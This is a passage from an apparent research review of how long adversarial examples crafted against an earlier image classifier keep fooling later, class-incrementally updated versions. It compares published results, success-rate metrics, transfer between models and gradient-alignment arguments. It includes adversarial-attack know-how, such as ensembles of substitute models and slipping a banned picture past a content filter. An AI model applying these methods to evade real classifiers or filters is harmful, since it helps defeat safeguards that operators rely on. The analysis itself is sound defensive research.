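Fine-tuning, at the other extreme, provides little evidence about adversarial examples. Liu and colleagues suggest that attacks score low on it because of severe forgetting, and the accuracy figures support this. A model that recognised its ten newest classes perfectly and nothing else would score 100% after the first step, 50% after the second and 10% after the last, which averages 29.3%. The fine-tuned model averaged 26.23%. It had apparently forgotten the target class, "train", by the second step, so it would have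 mislabelled a real photograph of a train too. MI-FGSM's 7.29% is the average an attack would get if it fooled the first model on 73% of pictures and then never worked again.

With replay and iCaRL, SAE's success rate became unstable after about 70 classes. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the fixed-size store of old images, which they say fills up at that point and leaves the model less able to retain old classes. This explanation is doubtful for iCaRL as Rebuffi and colleagues designed it, because its store is already full after the first step and should not change abruptly at 70 classes.

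### What the longer-lasting attack suggests about the cause

SAE is based on the idea that ordinary perturbations fade because they fit the first model too closely. MI-FGSM exploits whatever raises the target's score in that model, including quirks that the next update may erase. SAE also ties the perturbation to the general meaning of the target class, taken from CLIP, which was trained on a vast number of captioned pictures and does not change when the company updates its classifier. A second component leaves out public pictures that already resemble the target, because they would blur that meaning.

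Liu and colleagues tested the two components separately on CIFAR-100. With neither component, the attack scored 21.64%, the same as MI-FGSM. Leaving out the confusing pictures raised this only to 23.13%, while the CLIP component alone raised it to 42.82%. Using both gave 50.07%. These results support the idea that reliance on a single model is a large part of the problem. But the scores are all averages over ten steps, so some of the gain may come from the attack starting stronger rather than fading more slowly.

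The ImageNet-100 results complicate the explanation. UnivIntruder, which uses CLIP without the first model, scored only 2.11% there, while MI-FGSM, which uses the first model without CLIP, scored 20.84%. General meaning alone was nearly useless against the later models, and the first model's outdated gradients worked much better. Liu and colleagues justify SAE's use of the first model by arguing that distillation and similar techniques preserve its gradients through later updates, which is close to Kim and Lee's reason for expecting old attacks to keep working.

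The main improvement reported for SAE, 31.28 percentage points, is over the average of six attacks, several of which hardly worked. Compared with the best existing attack on each dataset, SAE gains 17.6 points on CIFAR-100 and 8.9 on ImageNet-100.

Several of the supporting tests also use a favourable target. When Liu and colleagues varied the perturbation budget with "skyscraper" as the target, SAE's score fell from 77.37% at 32/255 to 68.48% at 24/255 and 54.15% at 16/255. Skyscraper was the second easiest of their ten targets, so a typical target would probably score lower at each budget. They also tested a sequence of five steps with 20 classes each, and another that began with 50 classes and added ten at a time, and report an average of 76.89%. In such short sequences, the first step counts for a fifth or a sixth of the average, which raises the score even if the attack fades just as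 fast.

The target matters about as much as the learning method. The next table gives SAE's SASR on CIFAR-100 for each target, averaged over five of the learning methods.

| Target class | SASR | Target class | SASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle | 87.20% | Snake | 39.20% |
| Skyscraper | 77.37% | Road | 37.12% |
| Train | 69.86% | Rabbit | 28.03% |
| Palm tree | 65.24% | Shrew | 25.92% |
| Table | 52.04% | Cloud | 18.22% |

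Five of the ten targets have averages below 50%, although Liu and colleagues write that the average exceeds 50% for all targets. They may have meant the mean of the ten, which is 50.02%. They attribute the low scores for "cloud" and "shrew" to the confusing semantics of those classes and to the model's declining performance on them, but they do not report the per-class accuracy figures that would test this explanation.

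The high scores count more against the view that updates defeat old attacks. With WA, the perturbation for "bicycle" had an average success rate of 99.98% over the ten steps, so the rate cannot have dropped below 99.7% after any of them. With DER, the average was 99.57%. An attacker who had only the model from the first step and knew the names of the later classes could still have made the final model classify almost any picture as a bicycle, after nine updates and 90 new classes.

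## The view that this is ordinary transfer between related models

An adversarial example made for one model often fools another, even when the two share no weights. Kim and Lee's results may therefore need no special explanation, since the attacker's old copy and the model now in use are related classifiers. On this view, continual learning matters only because it determines how similar the two versions are. The more an update changes the model, the fewer old attacks still work, whether or not the update adds classes.

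Nearly all the evidence for this comes from models with a fixed set of classes. The researchers were asking other questions and took no side in Kim and Lee's disagreement with Liu and colleagues.

### Transfer between separately trained models

Researchers noticed transfer almost as soon as they noticed adversarial examples. In its review of earlier work, *Closer Look at the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (Waseda, Nishikawa and colleagues, 2021) credits Szegedy and colleagues with showing that an adversarial example can fool a network that has a different architecture or was trained on entirely separate images. Papernot and colleagues then found that examples also transfer between different kinds of machine learning, such as neural networks and decision trees. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that this happens because models that learn the same task from the same data compute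 similar functions, so a change that misleads one tends to mislead the others.

The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) ranks transfer as easiest between networks that share an architecture but learned from different data, harder between different architectures trained for the same task, and hardest between networks trained for different tasks. A class-incremental update doesn't fit this ranking. The later model inherits the earlier one's weights, which makes the two closer than any pair in the survey, but the later model also has a larger task.

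In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) estimated that the adversarial examples around a picture fill a connected region with about 25 dimensions, so an attacker has many independent directions to choose from. Two models share a significant part of this region, and their decision boundaries lie close together even in directions unrelated to an attack. Tramèr and colleagues also constructed cases in which transfer does not occur, and concluded that a model might resist transferred attacks while remaining vulnerable to direct ones.

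Similar models don't share every adversarial example. Waseda and colleagues cite work by Nakkiran and colleagues, who deliberately made examples that fool one network but not another with the same architecture and training data. Transfer therefore depends on the attack as well as the models. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) tested transfer between two copies of Inception v3, an image classifier, that differed only in their random starting weights and the order of their training examples, and between these and two variant designs. The results suggested that the better an attack method fools the source model, the worse its examples transfer. Kim and Lee found the same pattern on CIFAR-100, where AutoAttack was the strongest direct attack and its examples made against earlier models lost the most effectiveness. The pattern had already appeared in separately trained networks nine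 years earlier, which supports the claim that class-incremental learning adds little beyond ordinary transfer.

Transfer can also work better in one direction than in the other. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) tested all 306 ordered pairs of 18 ImageNet classifiers. Examples made on VGG 16, an older and simpler design, transferred well to Inception-v2, but examples made on Inception-v2 transferred poorly to VGG 16. VGG 16 and VGG 19 were the best source models overall, while features specific to newer designs may limit their examples to networks of the same family. Similarity alone does not easily explain these differences, since two models are equally similar in both directions.

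### Measuring similarity

Waseda and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether adversarial examples transfer better between similar models. They used Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and STL-10, which each have ten classes. For each source model $F_1$, they assembled a range of target models $F_2$. Some had a different architecture, some had the same architecture but different starting weights, and some shared both. Others were earlier checkpoints of the source model.

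They measured the difference between two models by how far a picture must move, in the direction of the attack, before each model changes its answer:

$$\text{Dist}(F_1,F_2)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big|\,d(F_1,x_i)-d(F_2,x_i)\,\big|$$

Here $d(f,x)$ is the distance from image $x$ to the decision boundary of model $f$, measured along the gradient of the source model's loss. The average is taken over 1,000 images that all the models classify correctly. A small value means that a change just large enough to fool the source model is usually about the size needed to fool the target.

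Waseda and colleagues then counted how often an altered picture fooled the target model, and how often it produced the same wrong answer as on the source model. They included only pictures that both models had originally labelled correctly and only alterations that had fooled the source. This is stricter than Kim and Lee's measure, which includes alterations that never worked. The correlation between distance and the rate of identical mistakes was below −0.90 in every case plotted, where −1 would be a perfect straight-line decrease. The correlation between the rate of identical mistakes and the overall rate of fooling was above 0.99.

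These correlations are strong partly because of how the distance is defined. It is measured along the attack's own direction, and Waseda and colleagues themselves describe it as directly related to untargeted transfer. A simpler idea of similarity gave roughly the same ranking, which is more informative. Attacks transferred best to models from the same architecture family and to earlier versions of the source model. In the comparison with earlier versions, however, the attacker holds the newest model and attacks an older one, which is the reverse of the situation this report considers.

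Even very similar models sometimes made different mistakes. On STL-10, with a single-step targeted attack, about 20% of the examples produced a different wrong answer on a model with the same architecture and starting weights. Larger alterations increased the number of identical mistakes but did not reduce the number of different ones. Waseda and colleagues attribute this to non-robust features, which are patterns that help a model predict a class but mean nothing to a person. An altered picture of a cat may contain patterns associated with both dogs and frogs, and two models may give those patterns different weight.

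In *Similarity of Neural Architectures using Adversarial Attack Transferability*, Hwang, Han and colleagues (2024) used transfer itself to define how similar two networks are, and compared 69 ImageNet classifiers with the resulting score. They computed the score from PGD attacks on 5,000 pictures and report that it correlates highly with scores based on AutoAttack, MI-FGSM and several other attacks, so the ranking of model pairs does not depend much on the attack. However, because the score is defined by transfer, it can't be used as evidence that similarity causes transfer.

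That requires measuring similarity without using an attack. *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks* (Klause and Bunzel, 2025) uses centered kernel alignment (CKA). Researchers show both networks the same pictures and record, for a layer in each, which pictures produce similar responses. CKA compares the two records and gives a score from 0 to 1. The paper does not cover class-incremental learning, though Bunzel also co-wrote the CIFAR-10 study of it described earlier.

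Klause and Bunzel compared 20 standard image networks under 14 attack settings and found no consistent correlation between CKA similarity and transfer. They saw signs of a correlation for AlexNet, the VGG models and the DenseNets, but none for the ResNets or RegNets. The two most similar networks, SqueezeNet and MNASNet, had one of the lowest transfer rates. For some attacks, a decision tree, a simple prediction method, could estimate transfer from the similarity scores and the numbers of layers. For targeted black-box attacks, 96% of its estimates came within one percentage point of the true rate. For FGSM and PGD, the attacks that Kim and Lee and Bunzel and Schwarte used, at most 4% did, and the tree predicted worse than always guessing the average rate.

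This is evidence against the simple rule that more similar models share more attacks, but it is not decisive. The CKA scores ranged only from 0.32 to 0.57, so the experiment included no near-identical networks. Two successive versions of one classifier would probably score well above that range. The success rates are also hard to interpret. Klause and Bunzel report that targeted PGD examples transferred more often than untargeted ones, 75% against 46%, which is the reverse of the result in the 2017 survey. Elsewhere they give a range of 75% to 92% for untargeted PGD, which is inconsistent with an average of 46%.

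### From neighbouring epochs to later generations

CKA may simply be the wrong measure. Another approach is to compare models whose relationship is known, starting with the closest relatives.

The most closely related models are versions saved a few epochs apart in one training run. *Efficient Adversarial Training with Transferable Adversarial Examples* compares a model with its own versions from the three preceding epochs, and with three models trained in the same way from different random seeds. It measures transfer with a ratio between the number of examples that fool the source model and the number that fool the target. On both MNIST and CIFAR-10, this ratio was above 0.93 for all three earlier versions, and lower for the models with other seeds. The paper puts the source count in the numerator, so a high value would mean poor transfer, but its discussion makes sense only if the target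 count is in the numerator.

The alterations also accumulate if an attacker starts from the previous epoch's altered picture instead of the clean one. With one new attack step per epoch, this raised the loss as much as a fresh 35-step attack over 40 epochs on MNIST, and as much as a 12-step attack over ten epochs on CIFAR-10. At the start of training, however, the weights change drastically and alterations soon become useless, so the method discards the accumulated alterations at intervals. These models all underwent adversarial training, so the exact figures may differ for models trained without it.

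A class-incremental update lasts many epochs and brings in new data, so fine-tuning is a closer comparison. In *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2020) trained a network on MNIST digits and fine-tuned it on USPS, another set of handwritten digits. The ten classes stayed the same while the images changed, as in domain-incremental learning. They then used FGSM on the original network to alter USPS images and tested these on the fine-tuned network. Like Kim and Lee, they attacked only images that the target model classified correctly.

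The fine-tuned model still classified 17.53% of the altered pictures correctly. Accuracy under attack was 70.59% when both models had started from a third network, trained on digits with coloured backgrounds, and above 80% when the two models were trained separately from scratch. All three results are for a budget of 0.125, on pixel values from −1 to 1. The attack transferred more often between models that shared more of their training history.

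To compare old examples with direct attacks, Zhang and colleagues define a transfer score:

$$\gamma=\frac{a_b-a_w}{a_w}$$

$a_b$ is the target model's accuracy under examples from the other model, and $a_w$ is its accuracy under a direct attack. A negative score means the other model's examples do more damage than the direct attack. For the network fine-tuned from MNIST to USPS, the score was negative at the budget of 0.125, so the attacker did better with the old weights than with the current ones. Kim and Lee's ER-ACE result looked similar, but their two rates covered different classes, whereas Zhang and colleagues used the same test set for both attacks. But FGSM takes only one step, and a stronger direct attack would probably have done more damage than the old examples.

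The 82% may also overstate how often adversarial examples still work after a typical update. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned on 74 USPS pictures, while one ten-class step on CIFAR-100 adds 5,000. With so little new data, the network probably changed little. In another comparison, with equal amounts of data, examples transferred better when the original network had learned from USPS, which looks like MNIST, than when it had learned from the coloured digits. The similarity of old and new data therefore seems to matter even when no classes are added, which is similar to Bunzel and Schwarte's finding about new classes.

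A model retrained with a different random seed shares almost everything with the original except its weights. Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, tested attacks on such models using Magika, a Google model that identifies file types and that Gmail used to choose which specialised malware scanner should examine an attachment. The attacks changed a few of the 1,536 bytes that Magika reads. About 90% succeeded when they were made using the target model's own weights. When they were made on one model and tried on another trained with a different seed, 35% succeeded with ten bytes changed.

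That large drop suggests that much of a direct attack's success depends on details of one set of weights. But an attacker who can train models can regain most of the lost success. Nasr and colleagues trained several substitutes on similar data and searched for changes to the input that fooled all of them at once. Even one additional substitute helped considerably, and with more, the success rate approached that of a direct attack. An attacker who collects successive versions of a class-incremental model could use them in the same way, but versions from one training history probably differ less than independently trained substitutes, so each extra version would help less.

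Models from later years usually differ in architecture and training method as well as weights. Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021) ran a short experiment on such models in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, a paper mainly about altered photographs in training data. They used PGD, with a budget of 16/255, to make pictures that fooled each of four ImageNet classifiers available in 2015. They then tried these pictures on 14 models published between December 2015 and October 2020. The table shows eight of these models. Its last column gives the smallest share of previously correct answers that each model could have lost, calculated from the two accuracy figures.

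| Model | Published | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, altered | Correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | Dec 2015 | 76% | 8% | 89% |
| DenseNet-121 | Aug 2016 | 77% | 11% | 86% |
| Dual Path Network-107 | Jul 2017 | 80% | 25% | 69% |
| WSL-ResNeXt-101 | May 2018 | 85% | 49% | 42% |
| SSL-ResNeXt-101 | May 2019 | 82% | 26% | 68% |
| SWSL-ResNeXt-101 | May 2019 | 82% | 44% | 46% |
| ResNeSt-101 | Apr 2020 | 79% | 38% | 52% |
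| ViT-16 | Oct 2020 | 83% | 57% | 31% |

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues found that ViT-16, the newest model they tested, lost nearly a third of its correct answers to pictures made to fool the 2015 networks, even though its design was quite different from theirs. These figures support a weaker claim than the paper's conclusion that adversarial examples do not transfer across time and that the attack is nearly ineffective on later models.

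SSL-ResNeXt-101 and SWSL-ResNeXt-101 share an architecture and a publication date, but their developers trained them differently. One lost at least 68% of its correct answers and the other 46%. Results like these support the view that an attack's success depends on changes in the model rather than on the passage of time.

The numbers from these experiments are not directly comparable. ResNet-101 lost a larger share of its correct answers than the fine-tuned digit network, though it had inherited nothing from the models under attack. The attacker in that case used four source models, including a smaller ResNet, so a well-designed attack can evidently make up for a distant relationship between models. Comparisons within each study are safer. Examples transferred better between neighbouring epochs than between models trained from different seeds, better after fine-tuning than after separate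 training, and better to the models of 2015 and 2016 than to most later ones.

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues also point out that in an ordinary evasion attack, the operator deploys a model first and the attacker then adapts to it, which favours the attacker. The order is reversed once altered pictures are in circulation, because the attacker can no longer change them but the operator can still change the model.

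### What this predicts for a class-incremental model

If transfer depends on how similar the versions of a model are, old attacks should hold up best under learning methods that keep each version most similar to the one before. Kim and Lee's AutoAttack results on CIFAR-100 fit this well. With iCaRL, which uses distillation to keep the network's scores close to its earlier ones, examples from the first step kept about 70% of the direct attack's success rate. They kept 51% with ER-ACE and 33% with ER-AML, which carry over weights and replay old images but don't use distillation, and 11% with GDumb, which trains each model from scratch.

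Kim and Lee's FGSM results show no such order. On the same measure, old examples kept 87% of their strength against GDumb and 83% against iCaRL. FGSM is a crude attack, and its examples plausibly transfer easily even between unrelated models, given the inverse relationship that *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* suggested. That would explain the missing order, but it would also make a high FGSM rate weak evidence that the two versions of a model are alike.

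The order is partly reversed on MNIST, where old FGSM examples kept more of their strength against GDumb than against ER-AML, even though the ER-AML models inherit their weights. Even direct attacks were weak on MNIST, so these results count for less than the AutoAttack results.

Liu and colleagues' high scores for PODNet, which restrains more of the network than most methods do, also fit this view. Research on separately trained models had already found that untargeted examples transfer much better than targeted ones. From that alone, one could have predicted Kim and Lee's finding that untargeted attacks last and Liu and colleagues' finding that targeted attacks fade.

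Researchers could test this view by continuing to train the first model on its original ten classes until its features have changed as much as they would over nine class-incremental steps. If this view is right, old attacks should then weaken about as much as they do when classes are added. If they weaken much more or much less, the new classes have an effect of their own. Neither study makes this comparison or one with joint training.

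### The growing set of answers

In all the experiments above that compare models whose relationship is known, both models have the same classes. The digit networks have ten classes, the ImageNet models have a thousand, and the two Magika models recognise the same file types. Zhang and colleagues wanted to attack an STL-10 model that had started from one trained on a thousand ImageNet classes. They decided that they could not use adversarial examples from the ImageNet model because its labels were different, so they used a CIFAR-10 model as the source and kept only the nine classes that CIFAR-10 and STL-10 share.

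In class-incremental learning, the later model always has more classes than the earlier one. The added classes can make untargeted attacks easier and targeted attacks harder. Transfer rates between static models don't measure the size of either effect.

A similarity score can miss the change altogether. If a later model kept the old features and class weights and only added 90 new weight vectors, the two versions' features would have a CKA of 1, the score for identical features. A new class could still outscore the attacker's target, as in the earlier streetcar example.

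The later model's competence on its old classes may also change in ways these experiments do not capture. Zhang and colleagues found that fine-tuned networks resisted direct FGSM attacks better than networks trained from scratch on the same small dataset. In one case, accuracy under attack rose from 50.86% to 84.96%. Kim and Lee describe the opposite in class-incremental models, which become more fragile as classes accumulate. If they are right, an old attack may keep working because the later model is easier to fool, even if it no longer closely resembles the attacker's copy.

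## Whether any wrong answer counts, or only a chosen one

Kim and Lee count any wrong answer from the later model as a success, while Liu and colleagues count only the answer the attacker chose. If an attacker alters a picture of a rabbit so that a model labels it a train, and a later model labels it a streetcar, the attack still succeeds by Kim and Lee's measure but fails by Liu and colleagues'. Much of the disagreement about old adversarial examples comes from cases like this, and the two teams could disagree even if they tested the same pictures on the same models.

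An old adversarial example that misses its target label still succeeds as an untargeted attack unless the updated model classifies the picture correctly again. The success rate that Liu and colleagues report counts correct labels and other wrong labels alike as failures, so it can't show how often the later models recovered the true label. For pictures outside the target class, every targeted success is also a wrong answer, so the untargeted success rate on those pictures could be anywhere from the targeted rate to 100%.

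Liu and colleagues leave out untargeted attacks because, they say, enough perturbation misleads these models anyway. That concedes part of the opposing case, but it is a weaker claim than Kim and Lee's. A large enough change will spoil any picture, whereas Kim and Lee found that a small change made with an outdated copy of the model is often enough to mislead the updated one. Liu and colleagues give no measurements to support their claim, and their perturbation budget is four times the one Kim and Lee used on CIFAR-100.

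The same split appeared years earlier in work on fixed models. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) includes one team's tests on networks it had not used to build its attacks. With a perturbation budget of 16/255, the team's untargeted examples fooled many undefended public networks at rates close to or above 90%. Its targeted examples transferred poorly if success meant producing the target class. When the team randomly varied the images while building these examples, the networks typically gave a wrong label other than the target. According to *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet* (2021), targeted transfer is so much rarer on ImageNet that many studies report only untargeted transfer and never check which wrong class the model predicted.

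Continual learners are not especially hard to push into a chosen class. Khan and colleagues attacked them directly and could easily make a model mistake any class, from any learning step, for a chosen class from another step. Something else must therefore explain the low targeted success rates in the later study, perhaps the age of the attacker's copy of the model or the use of a single alteration for every picture.

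### If the old scores stay fixed

Suppose an update adds new classes but leaves the model's scores for the old ones exactly as they were. Let $s_y(x')$ be the score of class $y$ on the altered picture $x'$, and let $a$ be the true class, which the first model already knew. The model gets the picture wrong if

$$\max_{y \neq a} s_y(x') > s_a(x')$$

Each new class adds another wrong-class score, so the highest of these scores can rise but never fall, while the true class's score stays the same. Once the model misclassifies the picture, adding classes therefore cannot undo the error. An attack that failed at first may start to work if a new class outscores the true one.

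A targeted attack toward an old class $t$ succeeds only if $s_t(x')$ exceeds every other score, and each new class adds another score to exceed. Adding classes can therefore make a successful attack fail, but it can't make a failed one succeed. The same update can increase untargeted successes while reducing targeted ones, because a prediction of the new class counts as a success for an untargeted attack and a failure for a targeted one.

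The table illustrates this with two pictures of rabbits, both altered to make the model classify them as "train". The two updates are separate, and each adds one class.

| Picture | Rabbit | Train | New class | Answer before | Answer after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.2 | 1.5 | Streetcar, 1.8 | Train | Streetcar |
| Second | 1.4 | 1.1 | Squirrel, 1.6 | Rabbit | Squirrel |

The model misclassifies the first picture before and after the update, but after the update it no longer gives the label the attacker chose. The attack on the second picture fails at first because the correct label, "rabbit", still has the highest score. Once the model learns squirrels, it labels the picture "squirrel", so the attack succeeds as an untargeted one, even though the attacker's copy of the model had no score for squirrels.

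New classes that resemble old ones could produce some of the increases in attack success that Bunzel and Schwarte observed, but fixed scores can't explain the decreases.

The second picture is evidence of an attack only if the updated model still recognises the original photograph. If the original scores 2.0 for "rabbit" and 1.3 for "squirrel", the model labels it correctly, so the alteration caused the error. If the original also scores higher as a squirrel, the update alone caused the error. Kim and Lee's measure excludes such pictures.

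The argument also depends on the first model having been trained on the picture's true class. That model will inevitably mislabel any picture from a class the operator adds later, and training on the new class may correct the error. Kim and Lee avoid this complication by testing only classes that the source model had been trained on.

Some attackers' goals fall between the two definitions. A person trying to get a banned picture past a filter needs the model to give it any one of the permitted labels. If the update adds a class that outscores the others, the picture still gets through as long as that class is permitted. If the class is banned, the filter blocks the picture even though its label is wrong. An untargeted success rate would overstate how often this attacker succeeds, and a targeted one would probably understate it.

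The assumption of fixed scores holds exactly for some real methods. SimpleCIL, a baseline in *Revisiting Class-Incremental Learning with Pre-Trained Models* (2023), takes a network already trained on other data and never changes it. It represents each class by the average features of its pictures, so learning a new class means adding an average. *Covariance-based Space Regularization for Few-shot Class Incremental Learning* (2024) describes a common design for learning new classes from a few pictures. The operator trains the feature extractor and class weights on an initial set of classes, then freezes them and adds an average for each new class.

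With either design, an attacker who has the first version knows every later version's scores for the original classes. An untargeted attack that succeeds on a picture from those classes will still succeed after all later updates of this kind, because the methods that protect the model from some kinds of forgetting also preserve its mistakes.

### How the reported rate can fall while the errors remain

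Kim and Lee leave out pictures that the final model has forgotten, so their success rate can fall even when no altered picture regains its true label.

Suppose an attack fools the first model on six of ten pictures that it recognises, a rate of 60%. After several updates, the model misclassifies four of those six even when they are unaltered, so the calculation excludes them. The attack fools the model on two of the remaining six pictures, which lowers the rate to 33%, although the model still misclassifies all six altered pictures that originally fooled it.

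The model might instead forget the four pictures on which the attack failed. The same six altered pictures would still fool it, but the rate would be 6/6, or 100%. The first case is probably more typical, because a picture whose true class scores only slightly above the others is both easy to attack and easy to forget when a new class is added. Kim and Lee's measure may therefore understate how many old adversarial examples still receive a wrong label.

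But counting every wrong label would also be misleading. If a model has forgotten all its old classes, its plain error rate on them is 100%, and the success rate for a target among them is zero. Kim and Lee's rate is undefined because it is 0/0. The fine-tuned models of Liu and colleagues have forgotten nearly all of their old classes.

Many pictures can drop out. In *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training*, Ricci, Biondi and colleagues (2025) trained one network on 50 CIFAR-100 classes and a second on all 100. On 14.04% of the test pictures from the original 50 classes, the first network was right and the second was wrong. That is about a fifth of the pictures the first network had recognised. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) calls such changes negative flips, and changes from wrong to right positive flips. The second network was trained from scratch on data for every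 class, so a continual learner with little access to old data might have more negative flips.

Ricci and colleagues attribute many negative flips to shrinking margins. A picture's margin is its true class's score minus the highest score of any other class. In a small demonstration on CIFAR-10, learning to recognize dogs interfered with the model's features for cats. If old scores stay fixed, a new class can reduce a picture's margin but never increase it. In practice, training also rearranges the old classes to make room for the new ones.

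### When the old scores drift

Most learning methods change the old scores, because training moves the features, the class weights or both. *Selective Backpropagation for Efficient Few-Shot Class-Incremental Learning* (2026) points out that freezing only the class averages doesn't prevent this, since the underlying network can still change. Its method restricts these changes but still permits some.

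iCaRL's old scores could change even if its feature extractor did not, because it recalculates each class average from a shrinking set of stored pictures.

An old attack can fail completely if the old scores drift, but not if they stay fixed. The first picture in the table scored 1.2 for "rabbit", 1.5 for "train" and 1.8 for "streetcar". If a further update changes these scores to 1.6, 1.3 and 1.4, the model now classifies the picture as a rabbit, and the attack has failed by either definition.

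Drift can also restore a targeted attack. If the same update had produced scores of 1.2, 1.9 and 1.8, the model would again label the picture a train. The success rate of Liu and colleagues' own attack fluctuated in some later learning steps. If it rose at any step on the same test pictures, some old scores must have changed, because adding classes without changing the old scores could only have lowered it.

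How much drift an untargeted attack can survive depends on its lead, the amount by which the best wrong answer outscores the true one. On the first model, the altered rabbit scores 0.3 higher for "train" than for "rabbit". If no old score moves by more than $d$, "train" can fall by at most $d$ and "rabbit" can rise by at most $d$, so the lead shrinks by at most $2d$. The image is therefore still misclassified if $d$ is below 0.15, whatever classes the operator adds. A targeted attack with the same lead over every other old class succeeds only if every new class also scores below "train".

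AutoAttack examples probably make the wrong class score only slightly higher than the correct one, so even a small change in the model during later learning could make them fail. Kim and Lee used AutoAttack without a target, so the weakness of its old examples can't come from missing a target. Whether a study counts any wrong answer or only a chosen one therefore can't explain the whole disagreement.

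The figures from Ricci and colleagues give a rough idea of how often updates undo errors. Their first network misclassified 33.27% of the old-class pictures and the second 40.40%, an increase of 7.13 percentage points. Since 14.04% of the pictures changed from right to wrong, 6.91% must have changed from wrong to right, which is about a fifth of the first network's errors. None of these corrections could have happened if the scores had been fixed.

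In another experiment, they trained only the final layer of a pretrained network. By the same calculation, 0.92% of pictures changed from wrong to right, or about one in fourteen of the original errors. The features stayed the same, but the class weights could still change. Fixed scores therefore seem a fair approximation when an update leaves the features unchanged, but a poor one when the operator retrains the whole network. However, these were ordinary mistakes on unaltered pictures, and adversarial examples close to a boundary may be easier to undo.

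An update can also create new weaknesses without adding a class. In *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates*, Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues (2024) compared seven existing CIFAR-10 classifiers trained to resist attacks. When one classifier was replaced with another that was more robust on average, attacks succeeded on some images where they had all failed before. The researchers made new attacks for each model, so they did not test whether examples that failed against the old model would work against the new one. Still, their result means that a rise in attack success after an update, such as the one Bunzel and Schwarte report, need not come from the new classes.

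Researchers could separate these effects by recording the label each later model gives to an old adversarial example. If the scores for old classes stayed fixed, an example would either keep its label or move to a new class, so a move back to the true class or to a different old class would show that those scores had drifted. If most examples that lost their target label had moved to new classes, targeted attacks would weaken while untargeted ones kept working, and both teams' main findings could hold for the same set of pictures. Neither Kim and Lee nor Liu and colleagues publish these counts.

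## Why an old attack can last or grow stronger

Most learning methods retrain the whole network, so the scores an attacker exploited in the old model change. Kim and Lee give two reasons why many old examples still cause errors. Successive models share directions of weakness, so the same change to a picture pushes it towards a mistake in both, and the attack can last. The later model is also easier to fool, because its loss rises more steeply as the network fits more classes. Only this second effect can make an attack stronger than it was on the attacker's own copy.

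### What an old perturbation does to a later model

Some simple calculus separates the two causes. Let $g_{\text{old}}$ be the gradient of the old model's loss with respect to the picture, and $g_{\text{new}}$ the gradient of the later model's loss. FGSM adds $\varepsilon \cdot \text{sign}(g_{\text{old}})$ to the picture. If the later model's loss is roughly linear over such a small change, it rises by

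$$\Delta J_{\text{new}} \approx \varepsilon \; g_{\text{new}} \cdot \text{sign}(g_{\text{old}})$$

In a picture with only three pixel values, an old gradient of $(2, -1, 1)$ makes FGSM raise the first value, lower the second and raise the third, each by $\varepsilon$. The old model's loss rises by $2\varepsilon + 1\varepsilon + 1\varepsilon = 4\varepsilon$. If the later model's gradient is $(3, -2, -1)$, the first two changes still raise the loss, by $3\varepsilon$ and $2\varepsilon$, but the third lowers it by $\varepsilon$. The total is again $4\varepsilon$, so the attack raises the loss as much on the later model as on the old one. A direct attack on the later model would lower the third value instead of raising it, and raise the loss by $6\varepsilon$.

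The old perturbation is therefore two thirds as strong as a direct attack on the later model, but as strong as it was on its source model, because the later model's loss is steeper. If the later gradient doubles to $(6, -4, -2)$, the old perturbation raises the loss by $8\varepsilon$, twice as much as it did on the source model. The direct attack raises it by $12\varepsilon$, so the ratio is still two thirds.

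In general, the gain is the product of the budget, the size of the later gradient and an alignment factor $A$:

$$\Delta J_{\text{new}} \approx \varepsilon \, \lVert g_{\text{new}} \rVert_1 \, A, \qquad A = \frac{g_{\text{new}} \cdot \text{sign}(g_{\text{old}})}{\lVert g_{\text{new}} \rVert_1}$$

Here $\lVert g \rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values in the gradient. $A$ is 1 if all the signs agree and −1 if they have all flipped. A flipped sign weakens the attack little if the pixel hardly affects the loss, so a perturbation can still work after many signs have flipped. When $A$ is two thirds, an old attack does more damage to the later model than to its source once the later gradient is more than 1.5 times the size of the old one.

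Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, derived the same division into size and alignment for any pair of models. If the budget limits the Euclidean length of the change, the alignment factor is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. They tested this on classifiers that distinguish handwritten eights from nines, and trained the source and target models on separate sets of 5,900 digits. Transferred attacks came closer to the strength of direct ones when the gradients were better aligned. Within each type of classifier, versions kept simpler during training had smaller gradients and were harder to attack. Experiments on Android malware confirmed the main findings.

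Whether an attack succeeds depends on how much it raises the model's loss and how large a rise is needed to cause a mistake. The later model may be less sure of the unaltered picture, so a smaller rise is enough. Suppose the old model made a mistake once its loss rose by $3.5\varepsilon$, and the later model needs a rise of only $2\varepsilon$. An alteration that raised the old model's loss by $4\varepsilon$ still works if it raises the later model's by $2.5\varepsilon$. A model can therefore become easier to fool because its loss gets steeper or because its margins shrink, and Kim and Lee measured only steepness.

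The formula could also explain the rises and falls in success that Bunzel and Schwarte reported. Learning a similar class may make the loss steeper around old pictures, which helps an old attack, but it may also change which pixels matter, which harms the attack. Their abstract doesn't include gradients that would test this explanation.

In the linear estimate, no old perturbation can beat a direct FGSM attack with the same budget, yet some of Kim and Lee's old examples did so against ER-ACE on CIFAR-100. Curvature may be responsible, as may the difference in the classes tested. With FGSM, examples from the second learning step had a success rate of 0.853, against 0.795 for the direct attack. With PGD, which takes smaller steps, the gap was half as large (0.850 against 0.821). Demontis and colleagues saw transferred attacks on training data outdo direct ones, and attributed this to smoother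 source models, which can lead an attack to a better solution.

### Evidence that successive models share weaknesses

Kim and Lee compared each earlier Split-MNIST model with the final one by calculating the cosine similarity between the two models' weights and the CKA similarity between their features on pictures from the first step. They then divided the success rate of each old attack by that of the direct attack. This ratio is sensible to compare with similarity because, in the linear estimate, the division cancels the later model's steepness and leaves the alignment.

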